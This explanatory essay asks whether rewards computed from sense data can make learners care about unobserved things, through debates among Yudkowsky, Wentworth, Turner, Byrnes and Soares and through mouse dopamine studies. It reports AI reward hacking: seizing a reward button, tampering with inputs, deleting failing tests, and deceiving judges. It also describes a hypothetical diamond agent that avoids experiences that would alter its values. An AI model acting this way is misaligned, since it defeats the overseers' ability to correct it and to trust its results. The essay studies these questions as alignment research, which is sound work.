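# Human care for things beyond the senses as evidence about reinforcement learning

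## The question: can rewards from the senses produce care for what cannot be sensed?

People care about many things they cannot perceive. A parent whose child disappeared ten years ago may want that child to be alive and happy somewhere, and keep wanting this for the rest of their life without ever finding out. Whether the wish comes true depends on the child, not on what the parent sees or feels, so a comforting lie would not fulfil it.

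Wishes of this kind matter to a dispute in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Many such systems learn partly by reinforcement, in which a signal scores the result of each action and training makes well-scored behaviour more likely. Human brains learn partly in a similar way, and on the usual account the signals that shape them come from the senses, such as the taste of sugar, the pain of a burn or a warm touch. If signals like these made a parent care about an absent child, then reinforcement can make a learner care about something it only infers. Some alignment researchers draw that conclusion. Others answer that evolution shaped human rewards in a special way, or that the care is weaker and less stable than people like to think.

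### Reward, world models and terminal care

Reward, in the technical sense, is a signal inside a learner that strengthens or weakens whatever the learner has just done or thought. In everyday speech, the word means the pleasant thing that sets off the signal. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who publishes as TurnTrout, gives the example of a trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs. The trainer starts by giving the dog a treat when it lifts its front paws. The treat causes an event in the dog's brain that makes paw-lifting more likely next time, and this event, rather than the treat, is the reward. In people, innate drives produce rewards. These drives are circuits that the genes specify, such as those for hunger and pain.

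A brain also builds a world model, a learned picture of what exists and what causes what. Hardly anything in it comes straight from the senses. For example, the brain infers that a tree is there from the light that reaches the eye. Wentworth observes in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

A latent concept is an element of the world model that stands for something inferred and never directly sensed, such as another person's mood. Demski, in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), uses depression to explain why a learner would form such concepts. If five symptoms tend to occur together, a model that connects every symptom with every other needs ten links, whereas a model with one hidden variable behind all five needs only five. The hidden variable makes the model shorter and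 often quicker to run, so a brain that favours short, fast models will tend to adopt it, whether or not depression is a single thing. Demski notes that many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. People adopt the variable for convenience, but they then come to care about it and want the depression gone.

Latent things usually leave traces that the senses can detect. A sensory proxy is an observable sign that usually accompanies the thing someone cares about, as a smile usually accompanies happiness. Proxies can mislead, since what looks like a smile may be a grimace. Terminal care is caring about something for its own sake, as when a parent wants a child to be happy and has no further purpose in wanting it. A landlord may also want a tenant to be happy, but this isn't terminal care if the reason is that happy tenants stay and pay their rent.

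### The difficulty

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky listed 43 reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone by default. Item 19 concerns the tools designers have for shaping a system's goals. They can feed it sensory inputs, give it rewards, and define a loss function, which scores the errors that training reduces. Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows how to use these tools to point a system's goals at particular things in the environment, rather than at "relatively shallow functions of the sense data and reward".

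Suppose designers reward a system whenever a webcam shows contented people. A recording held up to the lens would earn the same reward. Yudkowsky argues that no test of webcam images can guarantee the safety of people outside the camera's view. Better learning does not help, because many different states of the world produce the same picture. Ratings from human judges leave a similar gap, since a capable system could deceive the judges or replace them.

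Yudkowsky accepts that a system might acquire goals about the environment by accident. He writes that "Humans ended up pointing to their environments at least partially", though they also acquired many motives directed at their own inner states. The parent's care for the missing child is therefore consistent with item 19. It would be a counterexample only if researchers could find out how such care arises and then produce it deliberately.

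Wentworth describes the same gap from the point of view of the person whose values are at stake, using an ideal agent as a model. The agent's world model is a set of variables *X* with causal connections between them. Its utility function *u*(*X*) scores how good each state of those variables is, and it chooses the action *a* that maximizes the expected value E[*u*(*X*) | do(*a*)], where do(*a*) means that the agent takes action *a*. Most of the variables in *X* are latent, so the agent may never learn how well things have gone by its own standards. One of Wentworth's examples is a person who went missing ten years ago. The agent can even value the happiness of people it has never thought about. To choose well, it only needs to calculate how *u* changes with the things its actions influence, not the whole of *u*.

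Such an agent wants *u*(*X*) itself to be high, not just its estimate of *u*(*X*). Suppose a parent thinks there is a 30 percent chance that their child is happy. A friend offers to forge a letter from the child and supply a drug that will make the parent forget having agreed to it. After reading the letter, the parent would put the chance at 95 percent. An agent that ranks options by what it will later believe accepts the offer. One that ranks them by what it now expects to happen to the child declines, because the letter wouldn't change the 30 percent chance that the child is happy. Demski describes a corresponding choice in AI design. The designer can build a system that plans to receive high reward, which gives it a motive to seize its own reward button, or one that uses its current utility function to evaluate the predicted outcomes of its plans. Demski credits Daniel Dewey with naming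 the second, safer option.

A learner that has only a person's estimates to go on can mistake a proxy for what the person cares about. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In several of these worlds a genocide is under way, mostly out of sight. The person marks down only the worlds whose pictures happen to include mass graves, so the AI may conclude that people mainly want such killings kept out of the news. This is an example of what Wentworth calls the pointers problem, the general task of finding what, if anything, in the real world corresponds to the latent variables in someone's model. Sometimes nothing corresponds, as when a person wants ghosts to be happy.

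The formalism describes an idealised agent that stands in for a human being. It defines precisely what caring about latent things would mean, but it doesn't establish whether people do care about them or how they came to, which are empirical questions.

### The reply from human beings

Turner and Quintin Pope think the human case deserves far more weight than it usually gets. Both work on shard theory. A shard is a learned influence on decisions, formed by past reward and activated in certain contexts. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, describes the theory as a perspective on alignment based on what AI training shares with human learning within a lifetime. The reply to item 19 starts from the fact that people care about dogs, diamonds and friends, none of which is a sensation. Some process in ordinary brain development must produce such care, so researchers can study that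 process instead of reasoning only about ideal agents.

The ideal agent that Turner has most in view is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an intelligent agent that no real computer could run in full. AIXI considers every program that could have generated its observations so far. It gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that simple explanations count for more, and it picks the action that promises the most across the weighted programs. In another TurnTrout post, on what Turner calls general alignment properties, AIXI serves as the example of an agent that terminally values only its observations. Put AIXI in the parent's place and the difference is stark. Take two programs that will produce the same observations for ever, one describing a world where the lost child is happy and the other a world where the child is miserable. AIXI scores them equally. The parent does not, and this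 gives a usable test of care for a latent thing: whether an agent prefers one world to another when both would look the same to it. (An AIXI variant that searched its best hypotheses for diamonds could pass, though Turner expects it to lose its goal after an ontological shift, a change in the world model that removes or redescribes the objects of care.)

Yudkowsky also uses humans as evidence, but draws the opposite conclusion. He points out that natural selection optimised hard for one simple thing, reproductive fitness, and people do not pursue it. Turner thinks this is the wrong comparison, because AI training is much more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution. Evolution worked on genomes over many generations, while a brain changes within one life through small local adjustments that come from reinforcement and from learning to predict. Learning within a lifetime has also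 happened billions of times, in slightly different conditions each time.

Turner argues that human values are themselves a case of learners failing to adopt their reward as their goal, since people's rewards made them love children and friends, and few people want reward as such. This supports the hope that reward can produce care for things beyond the senses, but it is less encouraging for a designer who wants to choose what a learner comes to care about.

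In the TurnTrout post about disagreements with Yudkowsky's list, Turner answers item 19 by arguing that a reward does not have to describe the goal. In Turner's phrase, "Reward chisels cognition". The dog trainer rewards lifted paws only because doing so leads to a dog that stands. If that is right, the webcam example shows that contented faces on a screen would make a terrible goal for a powerful system, but not what a learner would come to care about after receiving reward for them. Turner adds that nobody knows how to make a deep-learning system care about its sense data, either. This is a fair objection to treating sense data as the default goal that training produces. But it supplies no method for making a system care about things beyond its senses, and Yudkowsky's claim was that there is none.

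*My AGI Threat Model* (Byrnes, 2021) describes an agent whose value function runs over the latent variables of its world model, so that even an abstract step like differentiating both sides of an equation acquires a value. Reward signals keep updating this function. If we also assume that reward depends only on sense data, then reward is a function *r* = *f*(*s*) of the sense data *s*, while value is a function *V*(*z*) of the latent variables *z*. Because the two functions have different inputs, the learner can come to value something that its reward circuitry cannot detect. Whether it does depends on credit assignment, the process that determines which preceding thoughts and actions a reward strengthens. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) considers an agent that already has a concept of diamonds and receives reward for approaching one. The resulting update may lead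 the agent to value diamonds, gems, or anything shiny.

The disagreement over item 19 has since narrowed. In April 2026, the pseudonymous writer lc reviewed the whole list in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* and found this item irritating, because someone could watch an AI build a Dyson sphere, a structure that encloses a star, and still ask whether it only cared about its sensory data. Commenters objected that the question has consequences, since a system with a shallow sensory goal would end up tampering with its own inputs. One of them argued that no publicly known technique gives good reason to expect a language model to have preferences about the environment, and cited current models' tendency to pursue the appearance of success. Another replied that training had made models less likely to delete failing tests to get a passing result. lc conceded having argued against a straw man. The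 commenter who had defended item 19 also gave ground, leaning towards thinking that future superintelligences will care about things in the environment. On that view, the remaining problem is to choose which things they care about and to check that they do.

### The argument in four premises

Put as a list, the argument from human care goes like this:

1. The human brain computes its rewards from the senses.
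2. People terminally care about latent things.
3. Reinforcement by those rewards produced this care.
4. Whatever produced it in people could produce it in other learners.

If all four are true, then rewards computed from sense data can make an artificial learner care about things it only infers.

Premise 1 would be false if some innate drive took its input from the world model. For example, a circuit might produce reward when someone thought of a friend as pleased, even without seeing the friend smile. Evolution would then have wired reward to the latent concept, and the lesson for designers would be that somebody has to build the right circuit. Everything people know about the world reached them through the senses at some point, so the premise is trivial unless "from the senses" means that the reward circuitry processes sense data in a fixed and fairly simple way, without help from learned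 concepts.

Premise 2 may be false because people can be wrong about what they care about. The parent may really want peace of mind and be willing to accept the forged letter. Concern for strangers may really be concern for one's reputation. Behaviour is a poor guide here because, as Wentworth points out, an agent's choices depend only on its estimates, and caring about a person whose happiness it cannot affect makes no difference to those choices. The remaining evidence is what people say they want, which is weak, and the occasional choice that separates a fact from its appearance, such as giving a gift that no one will ever hear about.

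As for premise 3, reward is not the only thing that shapes a mind. Brains also learn by predicting, children copy adults, and adults sometimes argue themselves into new concerns. Prediction has a role in Turner's own account. A person who came to care about something with no relevant history of reward would refute the premise for that case. Such a person would be hard to find, because a lifetime contains so much reward that a defender of the premise can nearly always point to a nearby reward as the explanation. That explanation is too easy to supply to be worth much until defenders can also use it to predict which cares people will fail to form.

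Turner grants that brains and AI systems differ in architecture and training, and that this weakens the evidence. Premise 4 fails if the human process needs something that other learners lack, such as particular social drives or a childhood among people who care back. Even if premise 4 is true, it means only that such care could develop. Yudkowsky is worried about systems that search much more thoroughly than any person does for ways to satisfy their goals, and a parent's love has never been tested under that much searching.

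### What to ask of a human case

Many sensed rewards could have trained a parent's care for a child, such as the child's weight on an arm, laughter, and crying that stopped when the parent came. Someone who worries about people three centuries from now has sensed nothing comparable from them, so whatever reward trained that care must have done so less directly.

It also matters whether the person cares about the fact or the appearance. The forged letter tests this for the parent. Other cases need their own test, in which the sign no longer matches the thing and the person has to choose between them. Even if the person chooses the thing, the choice could have other explanations, such as an innate drive aimed at that object, a norm learned from others, or a wish to be the sort of person who cares.

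Psychologists call it extinction when a learned response weakens because the expected reward has stopped coming. If the parent's care for the missing child were simply a response trained by the child's smiles, ten years without them should have weakened it. If it has not weakened, either something else still produces reward, perhaps the thought of the child, or the care no longer depends on reward to keep it going.

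## How reward might strengthen a concept rather than a sensation

According to shard theory, a brain learns to predict first. A child spends its early years learning what tends to follow what, and this gives it concepts of faces and voices, and later of moods and intentions. When a reward arrives, some of these concepts are already active, and the reward changes how much they influence later choices. To strengthen a concept, the reward circuitry only has to fire while the learner is thinking about the thing it represents.

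### From a friend's smile to a friendship shard

The usual example is a friend's smile. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, includes it. Someone tells a joke, the friend smiles, and seeing the smile triggers reward. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet or thinking of the joke. The next time the friend is nearby, those thoughts come more readily and make the person more likely to spend time with the friend. Pope and Turner call this learned influence a friendship shard.

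So far, the example explains only why people seek out their friends and repeat their jokes. To explain why they also care about a friend's happiness, we have to suppose that "this will cheer her up" was among the thoughts that led to the joke. The reward then makes the person more likely to do things because they will cheer the friend up. If the person was instead thinking "this one always gets a laugh", the same smile and reward strengthen a taste for getting laughs. Turner makes a similar point about going out for pizza. Someone who goes while looking forward to seeing friends becomes more likely to act on thoughts of friends, while someone who goes thinking how rewarding the pizza will be becomes more likely to act on thoughts of reward. Turner expects that a person who did the latter often enough would come to want reward for its own sake.

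The effect of a reward therefore depends on what the learner had in mind, even if they were mistaken about what was happening. Turner imagines captors who blindfold someone, convince them that they are about to taste a lollipop, fake its smell and texture, and stimulate their taste buds electrically. The victim doesn't come to like electrical stimulation, because they didn't know any was involved. By the same logic, a fake smile that fools someone should strengthen their concern for a friend's happiness as much as a real one would. They could learn to value smiles apart from happiness only if they recognized the smile as fake.

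Once a shard has formed, it also affects planning. Turner asks why a person with a friendship shard wouldn't look for a plan that merely tricks them into feeling that they are with friends. Such a plan leads to sitting alone and daydreaming, and the person rejects it for the same reason the parent turns down the forged letter. But this assumes that reward strengthened the concept of being with friends. If it had strengthened the feeling of company instead, the person would find the daydream acceptable. The explanation therefore depends on which of several active thoughts the reward strengthens.

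### Turner's diamond story

Turner's story about training an AI to value diamonds is the most detailed proposal for how a designer could influence whether reward strengthens a concept or a sensation. Turner chose diamonds to avoid saying what humans value. In the story the AI eventually kills everyone, which Turner treats as acceptable because the only test is whether it makes a lot of diamonds. Turner made up many of the details and expects many to be wrong.

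The designers first train a network to predict large amounts of data, with more than the usual share about diamonds. Then they train it to imitate people carrying out tasks, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. The network has received no reward yet, but it should already have a concept of a diamond, because it needs one to make good predictions. The designers then let the network control a robot and reward the network when the robot approaches a diamond.

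At this point many rules would earn the reward, such as going to gems, to shiny things or to any object. So the designers swap the diamond for a sapphire, five chairs, a shiny white object or some other small object, and give negative reward if the robot approaches. "Go to gems" now fails on the sapphire and "go to shiny things" fails on the white object, while "go to diamonds" succeeds every time. Turner envisions between 50 and 1,000 trials.

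These contrasts rule out the obvious rivals, but they don't explain why the network would use its existing diamond concept instead of developing a new detector. Turner argues that each training update makes many small adjustments that together raise the chance of reward. Because the network already produces a strong internal signal when a diamond is nearby, a small change is enough to connect this signal to the decision to approach, while developing a new detector would take many changes. The update should therefore mostly make that connection. Turner also passes on Charles Foster's suggestion to put a label reading "diamond" under the stone so that the concept is even more active when the reward arrives.

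The diamond concept then has to keep influencing the agent's decisions as the agent becomes more capable. The designers set harder tasks, such as mazes and simulated games of chess, and put a diamond at the end of each. The agent solves a maze partly because it expects a diamond at the far end, so the reward partly reinforces the diamond concept. As long as decisions based on the concept lead to reward, training puts little pressure on the agent to replace it with another way of describing the world, which Turner calls "job security". The same tasks also strengthen other motives, including a liking for games and for power. Eventually the agent understands its own training well enough to foresee that some experiences would make it care less about diamonds, and it avoids them.

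Training does not always take Turner's easier path. Pope told Filan about language models that contain a concept of whether one sentence follows from another. When researchers fine-tune such a model to sort pairs of sentences on this basis, it sometimes relies instead on how many words the sentences share, depending on the examples they use. Having the right concept is therefore not enough, and much depends on training examples such as the sapphires and chairs.

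### Objections to the diamond story

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that a value learned in this way would survive. He argues that a robot rewarded only for approaching diamonds never learns to think. If the designers add tasks that demand thinking, the rewards from those tasks also strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Soares also expects the robot to learn many approximations of the diamond goal, such as valuing glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near a diamond rather than the diamond's existence. Turner replied that the planned tasks do demand thinking, and granted that the diamond shard might fail to form properly, but saw no reason why the approximations should replace that shard instead of existing alongside it.

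Soares worries more about what happens when the agent reflects on these motives and tries to make them consistent, and uses humans to show how unpredictable this is. Most people probably could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one, yet people can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this might conclude that they should care more about people they can't see, or that they needn't care as much about people they can. The stronger feeling doesn't always win, either. Someone who loves mocking a rival group and feels only faintly uneasy about it may side with the unease after thinking it over.

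Turner answered that an agent that chooses plans mainly by how many diamonds they lead to would not choose to become an agent that makes none. That seems right if the diamond shard controls the agent's reflection, but one commenter doubted that it would. The shards closest to the agent's planning, such as one for doing science or one for seeking power, might control most of the reflection instead. The agent might then treat its pull towards diamonds as people treat an urge for ice cream, which they plan around without thinking it important. This objection also applies to people, who can reflect on their concern for strangers and decide that it was only ever an urge.

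Soares added that the story doesn't address MIRI's original problem of building an AI that definitely optimises for one simple thing. Turner had not claimed to solve that problem and thinks posing it is a mistake. He and Soares were partly arguing about different questions. A system that made a few diamonds for the right reason would be enough to show that reward can strengthen a concept, but not to show how to aim a superintelligence at a chosen target, which is what Yudkowsky wants to know.

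In the comments on the diamond story, Wentworth objected to the contrast trials. If the people who give the rewards sometimes make mistakes, he argued, a rule that predicts their judgments earns more reward than "go to diamonds" whenever the two rules lead to different actions, so training should favour it. (In the friend's case, the brain's own circuitry gives the reward, and it makes a mistake whenever a merely polite smile triggers it.) Turner replied that, so early in training, the network has a concept of a diamond but none of the judging process, which it has never encountered, so there is no such rule for reward to strengthen. A few mistakes by the judges would leave only weak, stray habits.

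Wentworth answered that the rule need not describe the judges, because people make systematic errors and the rule only has to capture a simple pattern in them. If the judges regularly took cut glass for diamond, for instance, "go to diamonds or cut glass" would fit the rewards better than "go to diamonds". "Approach diamonds" also isn't a single concept the network already has. It combines the concept of a diamond with one of approaching, which requires some concept of the robot itself. Wentworth thinks that training will favour whichever rule is short in the network's own terms and fits the rewards well, and that the intended rule has no special advantage.

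Turner and Wentworth also disagreed about how much influence a rule loses when it occasionally fails to match the judges' verdicts. Suppose the judges err ten times in 1,000 trials, always in the same way. One rule matches their verdicts every time, and "go to diamonds" matches 990 times. If a rule's influence grows in proportion to its successes, "go to diamonds" ends up with 99 percent as much influence as its rival, and both shape the agent's behaviour. If each failure halves a rule's influence compared with its rival's, "go to diamonds" ends up with 1/1,024 as much and practically vanishes. Turner expected something closer to the first outcome and Wentworth something closer to the second. Turner conceded that the second would probably make the story fail even if the judges never erred. Wentworth thought that long training on varied data could have the same effect without the halving.

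In 2022 Turner replied that an agent early in its training would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. This reply looks weaker now because, as Turner had recognised by 2025, it overlooked language models. They can pick up such thoughts from their pretraining text before any reinforcement begins, so training on human ratings may well strengthen those thoughts. The reply applies better to children than to current AI systems, because toddlers have no idea that they have reward circuitry and have already cared about their parents for years when they find out.

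### A worked illustration

A small calculation shows what these arguments depend on. The numbers are invented for the purpose of illustration. Let *s* be 1 when a person sees a friend smile and 0 otherwise, and let *l* be 1 when the person believes that the friend is happy and 0 otherwise. The person's brain predicts how much reward to expect:

*V* = *w*ₛ·*s* + *w*ₗ·*l*

Both weights start at 0. After each trial, the weight of every active feature changes by 0.1 × (reward − *V*). Psychologists who study conditioning call this the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

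Suppose the smile and the belief always occur together and the reward is always 1. On the first trial *V* is 0, so each weight rises by 0.1. On the second trial *V* is 0.2, so each weight rises by another 0.08. The increases keep shrinking, and each weight settles at 0.5. The two features share the credit equally because the person never experiences one without the other. Half the value therefore goes to the belief, which the senses never detect, even though the smile alone triggered the reward.

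The outcome then depends on occasions when the sensation and the belief differ. Suppose the friend sometimes gives a polite smile and the person sees through it, so that *s* = 1 and *l* = 0. If the reward circuitry responds to any smile, the reward is still 1. When such occasions are mixed with genuine smiles, *w*ₛ climbs towards 1 and *w*ₗ falls towards 0. This is a simple case of Wentworth's argument, in which reward strengthens the sensory proxy rather than the concept because the proxy fits the rewards better. If polite smiles bring no reward, all the value moves to the belief instead. But that requires the circuitry to distinguish a polite smile from a happy one.

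The order of learning matters as well. If a baby learns to value smiles before it has any concept of another person's happiness, then by the time it acquires the concept, *w*ₛ has reached 1 and the prediction is already perfect, so *w*ₗ stays at 0. Psychologists call this effect blocking. It supports Turner's decision to have the network learn its concepts before it gets any reward. But it makes the human case harder to explain, because babies enjoy smiles well before they understand much about other minds.

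Now suppose that the friend moves abroad. The person often thinks of the friend as happy but never sees a smile, so *s* = 0 and *l* = 1. If no reward follows, each of these thoughts reduces *w*ₗ by a tenth, so after 20 of them it has fallen to 0.5 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.06. If the thought itself brings a reward of 1, as it could if an innate drive responded to thoughts about other people, *w*ₗ rises to about 0.94 instead. If the friend returns after the 20 unrewarded thoughts and starts smiling again, the two weights share equally the 0.44 needed to bring their sum back to 1. They settle at 0.72 for the smile and 0.28 for the belief, so the person now responds more to the smile than to the happiness it stands for.

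A different learning algorithm can give a different result from the same experiences. Policy-gradient methods, which are common in AI, directly adjust the probability of a response. In the plain version, the adjustment is proportional to the reward *R*, so 20 unrewarded thoughts (*R* = 0) change nothing. Most practical versions first subtract a baseline *b*, such as the average reward, and make the adjustment proportional to *R* − *b*. If *b* is 0.5, a reward of 0 weakens the response as much as a punishment of 0.5 would without a baseline. Whether care survives an absence therefore depends on whether the learner compares each reward with an expectation, and on what triggers the reward.

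In this calculation, *V* is only a prediction of reward. The landlord who likes happy tenants because they pay their rent could have a high *w*ₗ too. Shard theorists also claim that a concept with enough of this learned weight starts to act as a goal in the person's planning, but calculations like this one cannot establish that.

### Do desires fade when they stop predicting reward?

In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes responds to Beren Millidge, who argued in 2023 that empathy follows from the way mammalian brains learn. A brain can't try every possible situation to find out how rewarding it is, so it has to learn to estimate the reward from its internal representation of the situation. Millidge reasoned that because "I am happy" and "Ahmed is happy" have similar representations, some of the value of the first should carry over to the second.

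Byrnes replies by comparing tofu and feta. They look alike, but no adult likes feta because they like tofu. Anyone who has eaten both has learned to value them separately. Similarly, a person who eats tofu tastes it and feels full, but doesn't when someone else eats it, so their brain learns to value only their own eating. Byrnes allows for some spillover, in that a baby who enjoys hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. But the other person's hug triggers no reward in the baby, so the baby's brain corrects the mistake, and Byrnes doubts that the effect lasts five minutes.

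The friend's smile differs from this case because the friend's happiness did come with reward. But the objection still applies once the friend has gone. The belief that the friend is happy no longer predicts reward, and a brain that keeps learning will register the change, as in the fall from 0.5 to 0.06.

A commenter defended the idea that upbringing is enough, arguing that children depend on the people around them and so learn that other people's well-being is good for them. Byrnes answered that people drop such lessons when their circumstances change. Driving a car was illegal, dangerous and taboo throughout Byrnes's childhood, but Byrnes started driving without hesitation as soon as it was allowed. Byrnes also dropped the religious practices, bedtime and political beliefs of childhood. Besides, teenagers are notorious for being unmoved by their parents' well-being even while they still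 depend on it. The commenter responded that being nice to people is useful in almost every setting, so nobody has reason to unlearn it. That may well explain kindness towards neighbours and colleagues, but it can't explain care for someone who will never respond.

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes defends the assumption that people keep adjusting to whatever their reward circuitry currently responds to, rather than learning patterns of thought and behaviour in childhood and keeping them for life. Byrnes points out that the effects of parenting style fade after children grow up, and that adults take up many new habits and opinions. Exceptions include regional accents and some childhood phobias. This is decent evidence about habits and personality, but little of it concerns attachments to particular people, which often seem to last much longer than habits.

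The phobias suggest how a learned response could survive. Someone who is afraid of dogs avoids them, and so misses the harmless encounters that would weaken the fear. A commenter on Byrnes's post made the general point that people can experience only a small part of what might change them, and that a lifetime may be too short to reach the rest. Turner also relies on this limited experience. Some reinforcement algorithms provably find the most rewarding behaviour, but only if the learner tries everything often enough, which real people don't do. For example, most people never travel across the world to take cocaine, even though it would be very rewarding.

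People also avoid some experiences on purpose. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration" and gives a personal example, never having smoked for fear of addiction. Similarly, a campaigner halfway through a long nuclear disarmament project would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is. Byrnes regards this tendency to protect one's present desires as strong but not inevitable, since people often welcome changes in what they want and see them as growing wiser.

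These replies work well for temptation, where a new experience threatens to overwrite an old value and a person can decline the experience. They do much less to explain how care survives an absence. In that case, thinking about the friend without getting any reward weakens the care, and the only way to avoid this is to stop thinking about the friend. Turner describes a technique that might help. When a compliment arrives, Turner deliberately dwells on the careful thinking that earned it, so that the reward will strengthen the thinking and not the wish for approval. Someone could likewise think of an absent friend at happy moments. But Turner has only a hunch that the technique works, and people seem to go on loving those who are far away without practicing anything like it.

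Byrnes has a different explanation for why compassion lasts. In *Perils*, Byrnes proposes that the brain trains a detector for other people only while the senses are picking up a face, a voice or a human touch. When nobody is there, the detector stops learning but keeps working, so just thinking of a person can activate it and trigger reward. In the worked illustration, this would keep the reward for thinking of the absent friend at 1, because the circuitry that supplies the reward never learns from the friend's absence. If Byrnes is right, the argument from human care can't rely on its first premise, that the brain computes its rewards from the senses.

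### Whether the brain's teaching signal uses inferred states

Shard theorists and Byrnes both assume that reward can change the value of something a brain has only inferred. Neuroscientists have tested this assumption in mice by measuring dopamine, a chemical messenger that certain midbrain neurons release. The activity of these neurons resembles a reward prediction error, which is the reward an animal receives minus the reward it predicted, or (reward − *V*) in the worked illustration. This resemblance suggests that the brain compares rewards with expectations, which makes it more like the policy-gradient method with a baseline than the plain one.

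In 2017 Clara Starkweather and colleagues published an experiment in which mice smelled an odour and then received water after a delay that varied from trial to trial. In one version of the task the water always came, and in the other it failed to come on one trial in ten. When the water was certain, the dopamine response to it was smaller the longer the mouse had waited, as it should be if the mouse increasingly expected water as time passed. In the other version, the response was larger after a longer wait. The longer a mouse waits in that version, the more reason it has to suspect that no water is coming, so the water is more surprising when it arrives. The odour and the wait were the same in both versions, so the responses differed because of what the mouse could infer from them.

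Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018), in *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, made the hidden state easier to isolate. They trained 11 mice on an odour that came before a drop of sugar water. The drop was either 1 or 10 microlitres, and its size stayed the same for a block of five trials. A tone then marked the start of a new block. The odour and the tone were identical for both kinds of block, so a mouse could identify the block only from the first drop. Once the mice had learned this, the researchers occasionally inserted a block with drops of 2, 4, 6 or 8 microlitres.

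A learner with no notion of two kinds of block would expect roughly the average drop, 5.5 microlitres. A drop of 2 would be worse than expected and a drop of 8 better, and the prediction error would rise steadily with the size of the drop. A learner that infers the kind of block should react differently on the second trial. After a first drop of 2, it concludes that this is probably a small block and expects about 1, so a second drop of 2 is better than expected. After a first drop of 8, it expects about 10, so a second drop of 8 is worse than expected.

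On the first trial of these blocks, the dopamine response rose steadily with the size of the drop. On the second trial it no longer did, and a model with inferred states fitted the pattern better than one without them. The mice's licking in anticipation of sugar water changed in a similar way. After the second trial, they licked more if the drops were on the small side of the intermediate range and less if they were on the large side.

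In the model that Babayan and colleagues used, the predicted reward is an average of the values of the possible states, weighted by the animal's belief in each:

*V* = *b*₁*V*₁ + *b*₂*V*₂

Here *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the probabilities that the block is small or big, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the rewards the animal expects in each. After a surprise, each state's value changes in proportion to its probability. If a mouse is 90 percent sure it is in a big block, the value of "big block" receives 90 percent of the correction. This is about the simplest form of credit assignment to a latent concept.

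Later studies support the same conclusion. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* reports dopamine measurements from mice that chose repeatedly between two options. An animal that learns the value of each option separately shouldn't change its predictions about one after trying the other, but an animal that infers which situation it is in can learn about both from either result. The researchers found that this kind of inference strongly and consistently influenced dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, which receives signals from the midbrain neurons. The inference required the ventral hippocampus, part of a structure better known for its role in memory.

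*Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* shows that rewards can change an animal's choices by giving it information about the state of the world, and that this effect can occur independently of dopamine. Similarly, people behave differently at weekends because they know what day it is, not because they relearn the value of going to work every Saturday morning. A friend's smile may therefore both strengthen the thoughts that led to it and show the person who made the joke that the friend is happy. If someone behaves differently after a reward, they may have learned a fact without coming to value anything new.

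The hidden state in Babayan's task is also very different from another person's happiness. It is defined by the size of the mouse's own reward, so the mouse can check its inference with every drop of sugar water. Someone who cares about a friend's happiness may go for years without any check at all. As far as anyone can tell, the mouse prefers big-reward blocks only because they bring more sugar. A mouse that still preferred those blocks after the sugar had stopped would be more like the parent of the missing child, but these experiments did not test for this.

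## How much of human care is built into the reward

The argument from human care starts with the premise that the brain computes its rewards from the senses. Turner thinks this must be roughly true, because genes can't connect reward to a concept that a person hasn't learned yet. Byrnes thinks they can, and that human compassion depends on it.

### Can genes find a learned concept?

In July 2022, Turner compared genes with AI designers. Suppose designers want to make an AI value trees by rewarding it according to how many trees its world model contains. They would have to write the program that counts those trees before training, when there is no world model yet and nobody can predict which parts of the network will represent trees. The same problem applies to genes, which help to build a brain that hasn't learned anything. Turner thinks the cortex, which probably holds the world model, starts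 out with largely random connections. If so, genes can't specify a circuit that produces punishment whenever someone thinks "my friend is sad", because that thought has no predictable location in the brain.

The cells that carry signals out of the eye sit in much the same place in everyone, so genes could specify a circuit that takes these signals, responds to cute faces and produces reward. Turner infers that innate reward circuits are mostly simple ones like this, and that love of one's family and fear of death come from learning. He then had to explain why nearly all people care about others if no innate circuit can detect thoughts about them. Shard theory is an attempt to explain this.

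Turner argues against the idea that learning puts the concept of a person in roughly the same place in every brain, where an innate circuit could detect it. People who are blind from birth develop a very different brain layout, so a circuit tied to the usual place would miss their concept of a person. That would make blind people care less about others, but they care no less than sighted people do.

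One commenter suggested that genes could pick out a concept by its examples instead of its location. If genes encoded a few pictures of trees, an innate process could find the neuron that responded most strongly to all of them once the brain had matured, and connect reward to it. The commenter thought that genes might contain constraints that serve the same purpose, rather than literal pictures. For the concept of death, the constraints might be that it follows severe illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to do anything.

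Another participant objected that ideas of death vary too much between cultures, and that adults often have to explain to children that a dead person hasn't gone somewhere far away. The commenter answered that the match needn't be exact, since even people who believe in ghosts agree that a dead lion can't kill you. But the commenter doubted that the method would keep working in a mind much more capable than ours, whose concepts might be very strange. In that case, the method could have evolved in people and still be unreliable for AI designers.

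Turner accepted that such workarounds are possible in theory, but compared them to alignment proposals that sound plausible and fail when someone tries them. He first gave them less than a 4 percent chance of explaining why people care about others. By October 2024 he thought there was a 30 percent chance that genes have access to some learned concepts. He changed his mind because of gradient routing, a training method that confines what a network learns about a topic to a preselected part of the network. Genes might direct learning to particular areas of the cortex in a similar way. Turner's argument therefore still counts against concept-reading rewards, but by his own estimate it is far from ruling them out.

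### A detector that learns from the senses

Byrnes agrees with Turner that the brain learns its concepts from scratch. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), he calls the resulting difficulty a symbol grounding problem. The world model is a vast collection of patterns with no labels that an innate circuit can use, yet the circuit somehow has to react to the few that mean a friend is in trouble.

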